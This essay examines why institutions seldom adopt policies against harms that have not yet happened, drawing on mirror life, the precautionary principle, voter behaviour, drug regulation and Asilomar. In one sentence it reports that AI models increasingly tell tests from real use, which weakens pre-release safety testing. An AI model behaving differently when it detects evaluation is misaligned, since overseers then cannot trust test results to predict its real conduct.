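# Winning institutional support for policies against harms that have not yet happened

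## What is an anticipatory policy, and what support does it need?

An anticipatory policy is a rule, commitment or programme that aims to prevent a harm that has not yet occurred. Its supporters cannot point to victims, so they have to argue from theory, laboratory results and comparison with other cases. Institutional support is the willingness of legislatures, agencies, companies and research bodies to adopt such a policy, pay for it, comply with it and keep it. Much of the debate about when institutions should support these policies developed around environmental protection and now extends to biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI).

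One proposal of this kind concerns mirror life. Every known organism builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" molecules and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from such versions. No mirror bacterium exists, but Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that one could arrive in 10 to 30 years.

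In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists proposed that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, one made of mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, and *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins failed to trigger normal antibody production. Viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium. It would still find food, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of its members were initially sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

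They asked that research with this goal not go ahead and that funders publicly refuse to pay for it. They also wanted steps to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks. Work on individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs, would continue without new restrictions.

Many people would have to agree to a ban on creating mirror life. Researchers would have to give up a project, funders would have to turn applicants away, and chemical suppliers might have to report their customers. Legislatures would have to write the ban into law. Other countries would have to agree too, because an organism that escaped in one country could spread worldwide. So *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation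 RAND, recommends that the United States approach China first and start on legislation and treaties at the same time, because both take years.

### Adopting, funding, complying, keeping

The United States has adopted part of the idea. The White House science office approved a policy on dangerous biological research on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the preparedness arm of the US health department. The policy denies federal money to "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that makes a pathogen more harmful, and a footnote in ASPR (2026) includes the creation of mirror organisms. This is much less than the scientists asked for, because privately funded laboratories can still do the work.

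Adopting a policy is also cheaper than running it, and a government can pass a rule without funding the work it requires. Refusing grants costs the government little, but the policy sends borderline projects to an independent review body, whose reviewers must be paid. A system for tracking purchases of mirror molecules would need staff every year.

An anticipatory policy also needs people to comply with it. Wain-Hobson (2026), a long-standing critic of risky virology, lists three groups with duties under the US policy in his commentary *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*: the scientists who lead projects, their institutions and the federal agencies. He reads the policy as putting the responsibility on the lead scientists, who know the work best. They arguably also have the most to lose by reporting it.

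People can comply with a restriction that no law requires. A columnist for the Indian newspaper Mint, in *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, judged in May 2026 that the informal moratorium on mirror life had held so far. He credited five conditions: the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial capital had been invested, the community was small, no state had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were open to persuasion. This is one writer's explanation of one case, and the moratorium was less than two years old. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues still think some scientists may pursue mirror life despite the warnings. Signatories of a later appeal, writing for Think Global Health, argue that self-restraint is not enough and that the scientists' concern must become durable policy.

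Making a policy last is a separate difficulty. The American policy of July 2026 replaced one on much the same subject that dated only from 2024. This time the government moved towards outright prohibition, but a later administration could use the same power to loosen the rules.

### Harm, risk and two ways of being wrong

A hypothetical harm is one that nobody has yet suffered but that people infer from what they know. The inference can be well founded; the case against mirror bacteria, for example, draws on a good deal of ordinary immunology. A demonstrable harm is damage that has already happened and that investigators can trace to its cause well enough to convince people who did not expect it. If the cause is disputed, the damage does not change sceptics' minds.

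Economists and philosophers often separate risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as they roughly are to an insurer with decades of records on house fires. Under uncertainty, nobody has firm grounds for the probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. In everyday speech, "risk" covers all three. Mirror life falls under uncertainty because there are no past cases of mirror bacteria from which to estimate probabilities. Similarly, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) write in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that most experts who warn that AI could cause human extinction do not call this outcome likely, but say only that they cannot dismiss it.

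Policymakers acting under uncertainty can raise a false alarm, restricting something harmless and losing its benefits, or miss a harm by failing to restrict something that then does damage. Adamala and colleagues think a false alarm about mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. The wider American policy is harder to judge. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), specialists object that limiting carefully regulated research on pathogens could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. If they are right, too much caution about laboratories would lead to a missed harm elsewhere.

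Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell which error, if any, somebody made, because there is little damage to see whether a precaution worked or was never needed. An essay on the ethics of anticipation from the Knight First Amendment Institute discusses discrimination by machine-learning systems that help to decide about people. The damage has been smaller than a reader of the early literature would have feared. The essay attributes this to researchers who exposed the biases early and proposed remedies, though it could also have been a false alarm. The essay offers no measurement of what would have happened without that work, and generally nobody can.

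### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is a group of related rules about what to do when the science is incomplete. The rules differ mostly in who has to prove what.

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This lightens the burden of proof on advocates of a measure, but they still have to show that the threat is serious or irreversible and that the measure is worth its cost.

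The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, drawn up at a conference in Racine, Wisconsin, in January 1998, sets out the strong version of the principle. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if the causal links are unproven. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the wording doesn't mention cost-effectiveness, although the participants did call for examining the alternatives, including doing nothing. Above all, the proponent of the activity must carry the burden of proof. Adamala and colleagues take this strong position on mirror organisms, which they think should not be created "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they pose no extraordinary danger.

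The strong version would stop many useful activities if applied to everything, since almost anything raises some threat of harm. Taleb, Read and colleagues therefore limit the reversed burden to "ruin" in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery. They argue that a society that keeps accepting risks of ruin because each looks small will eventually suffer it. If each exposure carries a chance *q* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* independent exposures is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at one in 10,000, that is about 63% after 10,000 exposures and over 99% after 50,000.

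The arithmetic is sound for repeated gambles but less informative about a single exposure, where a one in 10,000 risk remains one in 10,000. Someone also has to decide what counts as a risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops but not nuclear energy, a classification many people would dispute.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

An institution that shifts the burden of proof must still decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when its effects are least known. By the time people know the effects, firms and users have come to depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

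Mirror life is an extreme case. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues warn that the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible, and they expect few reliable warning signs before it. The project page for RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* describes the usual method as watching a technology develop and managing the harms as they appear. That method fails for mirror life, whereas with most technologies control is lost over years and an institution that starts late can still achieve something.

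The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes a closely related problem for policymakers, which it calls the evidence dilemma. General-purpose AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious damage.

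A regulator can face the evidence dilemma without facing Collingridge's, which concerns the loss of control over time. Even if she could switch a technology off at any moment, without expense or disruption, people could get hurt while she waited for better data. Waiting also does not always bring better data. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety testing before release less reliable than it was.

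Some proposals call for building the means to act before deciding whether to use them, which is meant to make the choice easier. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, the few that develop the most capable general-purpose models, called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. They wanted this done through international coordination. Building such capacity also takes resources, and somebody still has to judge whether the danger justifies using them.

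### The break-even calculation and the demand for proof

The basic calculation needs four numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the harm occurs if nobody acts, over the period that the measure would cover. Let *L* be the loss if it does occur, *e* the fraction of the risk that the measure removes, and *C* the cost of the measure, counting lost benefits as well as administration. The measure pays if

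*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

and dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the break-even probability, *C* / (*e* × *L*).

If a loss would be $10 trillion and a measure that costs $1 billion would remove half the risk, then *e* × *L* is $5 trillion. The break-even probability is $1 billion divided by $5 trillion, which is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Someone who puts the probability of the loss at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% disagree by a factor of a hundred, but both should want this measure. Only someone who puts it below one in 5,000 has reason to refuse on these figures.

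The threshold rises in proportion to *C*. It also rises as *e* falls, and weak support lowers *e*. If the measure binds only one country, or half the laboratories ignore it, it might remove only a twentieth of the risk, and the threshold would then rise tenfold, to 0.2%. If nobody complies, *e* is zero and the measure is a waste of money, however terrible the harm.

Taleb and colleagues reject this kind of calculation for risks of ruin because they treat the loss as infinite. The break-even probability then falls to zero, and any measure that has an effect appears worthwhile. This makes the formula useless for choosing between measures, which is a reason to use large finite losses where possible.

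A demand for proof is a different test. Suppose every expert agreed that the probability in the example was exactly 1%. The expected benefit would be 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 trillion, or $50 billion, for a cost of $1 billion. But nobody could prove that the harm was coming, because there would be a 99% chance that it never would. An institution that insists on such proof will reject a measure whose expected benefit is fifty times its cost, and research that only confirms the 1% will not change its decision. The test can also favor measures that are not worth their cost. If a loss of $1 billion is certain, the demand for proof is met, but spending $2 billion to halve the loss would save only $500 million.

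Institutions can more reasonably ask what an estimate of *p* is based on. When *L* runs to trillions, the case for a policy depends almost entirely on *p*, and an advocate who can choose *p* freely can justify any policy. Analysts have ways of estimating *p* without a record of past disasters. For mirror life, Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules, which would improve the estimate without anyone having to build a mirror organism. An institution that insists on demonstrable harm would have to wait until someone had built one and it had caused illness.

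## Why do institutions usually act only after harm they can point to?

Institutions tend to wait for victims before they act, though few have a written rule to do so. This tendency comes from how people judge rare events, what voters reward, how issues reach a legislature's agenda, who pays for a rule, what courts require and how officials earn credit. These causes are largely independent, so removing one would leave the rest in place.

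### How people judge rare dangers

Outside the laboratory, people seldom get the odds in writing and have to go by what they have seen happen. Psychologists long held that people give rare events too much weight, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this pattern into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under risk. Psychologists' evidence for the pattern came mostly from experiments in which people read a description of a gamble with its odds and chose once.

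*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning. The researchers offered 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles with small real payoffs. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each press showed one outcome drawn from that gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

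One of the pairs resembles a decision about whether to pay for a precaution. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The certain option loses slightly less on average (3 points against 3.2). It was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds, but by only 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six pairs, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, and five were statistically significant.

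Small samples explain much of this. The typical student pressed 15 times, about seven for each gamble, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. Officials also have small samples. If a hazard has a 1% chance of striking in any year, an official with a 30-year career has roughly a three in four chance of never seeing it. If the hazard has never struck anywhere, no official has seen a case.

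The gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience is well established, and Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe it as systematic after a dozen years of research. Its cause is disputed. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error accounts for it. A student who has never drawn the large loss has little reason to fear it, and may be weighing what she saw sensibly. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that sampling error does not fully explain the gap. The cause matters in practice because better information should correct people who have seen too little, but it may not be enough for people who discount what they already know.

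*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) adds that people who learn from experience give recent events more weight than distant ones. A rare event has usually not happened lately, so people worry about it too little most of the time and too much just after it happens. This would help explain why institutions neglect some risks for decades and then adopt a burst of rules.

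People also overreact to dangers they have only read about. Weber describes parents who learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Some then refuse it, while doctors who have vaccinated thousands of children without seeing a seizure strongly recommend it. Vivid events have a similar effect. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the 11 September 2001 attacks, because people drove to avoid flying.

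People therefore have no general bias against anticipatory policy. A scientific warning is a description, and Hertwig and colleagues' results suggest that a legislator who reads one might overreact. But Weber argues that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that abstract statistics about distant harms rarely worry anyone. The students in the experiments also had to look at the odds, whereas a legislator can leave a report unread. None of these experiments involved an institution, and agencies employ analysts partly to correct for what individuals overlook. The psychology is better evidence about why attention to a risk rises and falls than about why a well-staffed agency would wait.

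### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters give elected officials any electoral reason to prevent disasters. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning. Their statistical model accounted for lasting differences between counties and nationwide swings in each election, so a county that always favours one party could not produce the result.

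Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, and they estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of more than fifteen to one.

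Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage during the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. When they included later years, assuming 4% interest and protection that loses 6% of its value a year, they valued a dollar of preparedness at about $15.

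That figure has a wide margin of error, from about $1.60 to $13 saved per dollar in one cycle, though even the low end would repay the money within four years. It is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably return less.

In Healy and Malhotra's tests, voters' response to relief spending depended more on who received the money than on when it was spent. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but gave no measurable credit for shared relief such as clearing debris. Spending in the year just before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, so the tests gave little support to short-sightedness as an explanation.

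Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors seeking re-election. A governor who had increased prevention spending gained 3.3 times as much support as one who had increased relief, even though the survey stated that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the eleven disaster-prevention measures (82%) that state legislatures put to them in general elections, compared with 75% of referendums from state legislatures on all subjects.

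Both findings can be true. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what the governor had spent, which real voters rarely know. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, which can only reflect spending that voters have noticed. I would put more weight on the votes as a guide to politicians' incentives, because a survey answer has no consequences and eleven referendums are few. But if the problem is that voters don't know about the spending, publicity could change those incentives.

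Politicians may also misread their voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but state legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicize a flood wall, so voters may never hear about it.

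Some voters may have good reasons not to support prevention. *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023), a study in rural Malawi, proposes that voters value effective preparedness but doubt that it will work. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty 2019) presents a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. The model's voters are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them and would punish one who spent more. The intuition is that voters who cannot see the danger also cannot tell whether a flood wall is necessary or a favour to a contractor. However, respondents surveyed by Gilens and colleagues did not rate the risk of corruption as a strong reason to prefer relief.

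### How problems reach the agenda

A legislature can deal with only a few problems at a time, whatever its voters want. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington to describe how it chooses them. Kingdon thought that three processes run mostly separately: problems attract attention, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood shifts. When these coincide, a "policy window" opens, and advocates have a short time to present their proposal as the answer to the problem that is getting attention.

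Kingdon's account does not make harm a necessary condition, because elections and changes of government can open policy windows, as disasters do. Harm still gives advocates an advantage, because those who can point to a disaster do not have to argue that a problem exists.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied disasters as "focusing events". He defined these as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm could follow. They affect a particular place or group, and the public learns of them at about the same time as policymakers, so officials cannot settle the matter quietly first. Birkland compared what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use the event. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for safety measures after earthquakes,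 but no comparable group existed for hurricanes, which did less to change the debate in Congress.

Even a costly disaster often leads to no prevention. In Healy and Malhotra's data, damage in a county raised relief spending there but had no significant effect on preparedness spending. The exceptions were disasters that dominated the national news, but attention to those faded. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood and hurricane protection the top concern. The questions differed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the whole drop.

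### Who pays and who benefits

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can defeat a much larger one. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and bring 200 million people an expected benefit of $5 each. The rule is worth having, since it costs $500 million and brings $1 billion. But each company has $100 million at stake and will hire lobbyists, while few people would spend an afternoon defending $5. People also get the benefit whether or not they help win it, so they have a reason to leave the work to others.

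James Q. Wilson applied this reasoning to regulation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He thought a rule that burdens a few people and benefits many usually needs a skilled advocate to speak for those who have not organised, often helped by a scandal or crisis. He called this entrepreneurial politics.

It is also harder to build support for anticipatory policy because the people it would save do not know who they are, so they cannot organise. A disaster persuades sceptics and also creates a lobby, because the victims now know who they are, have a great deal at stake, and can organise as effectively as the companies.

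People organise more than Olson's theory predicts. Large environmental and consumer groups emerged in the years after his book and won major laws over industry opposition. But GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, which summarises a comparison of biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids, concludes that efforts against global risks often depend on the support of people who would lose from them. Even extreme severity may not be enough to produce action. Policymakers came to take asteroids seriously, although people once laughed at the subject. Interest-group theory suggests this was partly because searching the sky with telescopes threatens hardly anyone's business.

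### What courts and reviewers require

An agency that wants to act early may still have to satisfy a judge. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace air limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The evidence came mainly from workers exposed to well over 10 parts per million, and OSHA had little data on exposures below that level. It reasoned that no exposure to a carcinogen is known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve.

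The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five to four in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion for a plurality of the justices. He held that before setting a new limit, OSHA must show it is "more likely than not" that the existing one leaves a significant risk. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not count as significant, but a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well count.

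Stevens allowed OSHA to rely on cautious assumptions and did not require demonstrable harm or anything close to scientific certainty. OSHA then estimated the risk numerically and in 1987 issued the same limit of 1 part per million. Justice Thurgood Marshall had objected in his dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. Employers could legally expose workers to levels up to the old limit for the seven years OSHA took to replace the rule.

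The test is harder to meet for dangers that scientists understand poorly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a chemical kills one worker in 100 and an 80% chance that it is harmless. The average risk is one death in 500 workers, twice Stevens's example of a risk that might be significant. On a literal reading, the agency still fails the test, because the chemical is more likely than not to be harmless. Yet the agency could pass the test for a chemical that is certain to kill one worker in 1,000, even though the average risk is half as large.

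Private citizens who sue in an American federal court must generally show an injury that has already happened or is imminent, which makes it harder for them to get a court to prevent a more distant harm.

Since 1981, presidents have required most regulatory agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules, and a White House office reviews the results. Agencies can often estimate costs from the price of equipment and staff. They have no comparable data on a harm that has never occurred, so they may give a dollar figure for the costs but only describe the benefits in words.

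Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance, recommends a threshold analysis, also called a break-even analysis. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, where nobody can give a reliable probability of attack. The method lets a rule go forward without past cases, but reviewers still have to judge whether the threshold is plausible, and they can disagree.

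### Successes that leave no trace

Officials who prevent a disaster cannot show that they did. Suppose a programme halves the yearly chance of a disaster, from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without the disaster is 82% if there is no programme and 90% if there is one. A decade without the disaster is only about 1.1 times as likely with the programme, so it is almost no evidence that the programme worked, and a politician looking for savings can reasonably ask what the money bought. There is still about a 10% chance that the disaster will happen within the decade, and if it does, the programme will look like a failure.

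Before the year 2000, many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would fail when the date changed to 00. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Defenders of the spending took this as proof that the repairs had worked. Critics pointed out that countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. This comparison is better evidence than the lack of failures alone, but those countries also used software that others had already repaired.

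Prevention may earn credit when people can see it being done. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra report that the change in vote share from 1996 to 2000 for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration still cancelled the programme, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. People credited the programme with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

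### Why drug regulators lean towards caution

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an important exception because it routinely acts before harm occurs. A company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown the agency that the medicine is safe and effective. Critics complain more often that the FDA approves medicines too slowly than that it waits until people are harmed to act.

Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make two kinds of mistake, and the public sees one more easily than the other. If they approve a dangerous drug, patients fall ill, doctors trace the illness to the drug, and journalists can find out who approved it. If they delay a good drug, some patients die of the disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. Alexander Schmidt, who then ran the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could find no case in which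 a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

People blame officials for the victims they can see. For most hazards, those are people harmed by inaction, and they appear only after the harm. At the FDA, however, they are people harmed by drugs the agency approved, and officials can avoid that harm by saying no. Refusing is easy because the law keeps a drug off the market until the agency approves it. The company must also pay for the evidence, so the FDA does not need to find its own data before it can object.

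The FDA gave more weight to the harm of delaying drugs once the people harmed became visible. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS organised, protested outside the agency's headquarters and demanded access to experimental drugs. They knew they were dying and which drugs they were waiting for. The agency widened early access and sped up its reviews of drugs for life-threatening diseases.

The FDA can be too cautious. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how strict the standard of proof should be if regulators counted the harm from both approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. They found the usual standard much too strict for drugs against some of the deadliest cancers, and too lenient for some milder conditions. The FDA's powers also came partly in response to harm that had already happened, since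 Congress strengthened them in 1962 after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

### Errors and reasonable guards

Waiting for harm is sometimes the cheaper policy. Suppose an institution receives 100 warnings and knows that five are true, but not which five. A fully effective measure against each danger would cost $1 billion, so acting on every warning would cost $100 billion. Waiting to adopt each measure until the danger first causes damage would cost $5 billion plus the damage from five first incidents. Waiting is cheaper if those incidents cause less than $19 billion of damage each on average.

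Waiting for evidence of harm works for many ordinary hazards because the first incidents are small and the damage can be stopped. A faulty appliance starts a few fires, the manufacturer recalls it, and the fires stop. Waiting fails if the first incident is enormous or if nobody can regain control afterwards, as Adamala and colleagues fear with mirror bacteria. An institution that has dealt successfully with a hundred faulty appliances may wait out of habit even when facing a hazard of this second kind.

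Some of these mechanisms are errors that better information could correct. People who treat a short record without accidents as strong evidence that a rare accident cannot happen are relying on too small a sample. Legislators who think voters care only about relief also seem to be wrong.

The benzene ruling is closer to a reasonable safeguard. An agency that could regulate any substance without estimating its risk could impose very large costs without any benefit, and OSHA did get its limit once it had done the analysis. The flaw is the "more likely than not" standard, under which a one in five chance of a serious danger can count as zero. Voters also have reason to distrust spending they cannot check, although they lose useful flood walls as well as wasteful ones.

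Lobbying by those who would pay for a rule is harder to classify, since a company that fights a costly rule may have judged the risk correctly. How hard it lobbies depends on how much it stands to lose, so it will fight a necessary rule as hard as a needless one, and will sometimes block a needless one only by luck.

Flood and hurricane policy suggests that caution about evidence explains only part of the delay. These disasters recur, the damage records go back decades, and nobody seriously disputes the danger. Doubt about the harm therefore cannot explain why the United States spent more than fifteen times as much on relief as on preparedness, even though each dollar of preparedness prevented several dollars of damage.

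## When have rules come before the harm?

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) reports that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Two American drug laws are standard examples. In both cases, a bill was already pending in Congress when the disaster happened, so the disaster explains the law's timing better than its origin. In other cases, scientists or governments acted while the harm was still a prediction.

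### Two drug laws that followed disasters

In the 1930s American law did not require a company to test a medicine before selling it. Reformers introduced a bill in 1933 to replace the weak 1906 drug law, but it stalled in Congress. People were already dying from drugs such as dinitrophenol, which also blinded some users.

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet and powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Reports of deaths reached the American Medical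 Association on 11 October.

The FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work tracing the bottles. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The unrecovered medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA could seize the product only on a technicality, because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to seize it.

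President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports. According to the FDA's *Part II*, a history of the act, public outcry pushed the bill through Congress and reshaped its provisions on drugs. Ballentine reports that Congress added the section on new drugs to prevent another such tragedy. That section required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. Congress could act quickly because a bill was already waiting, but the bill's most precautionary part was a response to the deaths.

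That section later protected Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in more than 40 countries, partly as a remedy for morning sickness. In *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, FDA historian John Swann recounts how Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer, received the American application in September 1960. It would have taken effect automatically if she had not acted within 60 days. She thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research and sent the application back. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide.

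Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed his 1961 bill, and the White House did not support it at first. In July 1962 Kefauver and his staff gave Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. Reporters then learned that the company had distributed thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials. Swann counts about 17 affected births in the United States, around ten of them connected to those trials. President Kennedy signed the bill in October.

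The law's most important new requirement was that companies prove a drug effective. This would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Other provisions, such as closer supervision of trials and a requirement for patients' consent, were more relevant to the disaster. Approvals of new drugs also fell, from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 in the decade after, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. These averages don't show how many of the missing drugs would have helped patients, or how much of the fall the law caused.

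Kelsey's refusal also complicates the claim that harm comes first. Congress wrote the 1938 rule because of one poisonous solvent, but the rule covered every new drug, including those with undiscovered dangers. A law written in response to one harm can also cover later ones if legislators write it broadly enough.

### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that bacteria carrying a cancer-causing gene could spread from person to person, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. He contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop, and Mertz gave it up. Berg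 saw no real danger at first, but he eventually agreed to wait because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

Other scientists soon showed that bacteria could copy genes from distant species. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay, and might end, some worthwhile research.

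Many scientists protested the pause in some recombinant DNA experiments, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, to restart most of the work under safety rules.

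The central rule was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind airlocks and showered on leaving. The scientists also wanted to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They expected to revise these rules as they learned more, and proposed research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive in the wild.

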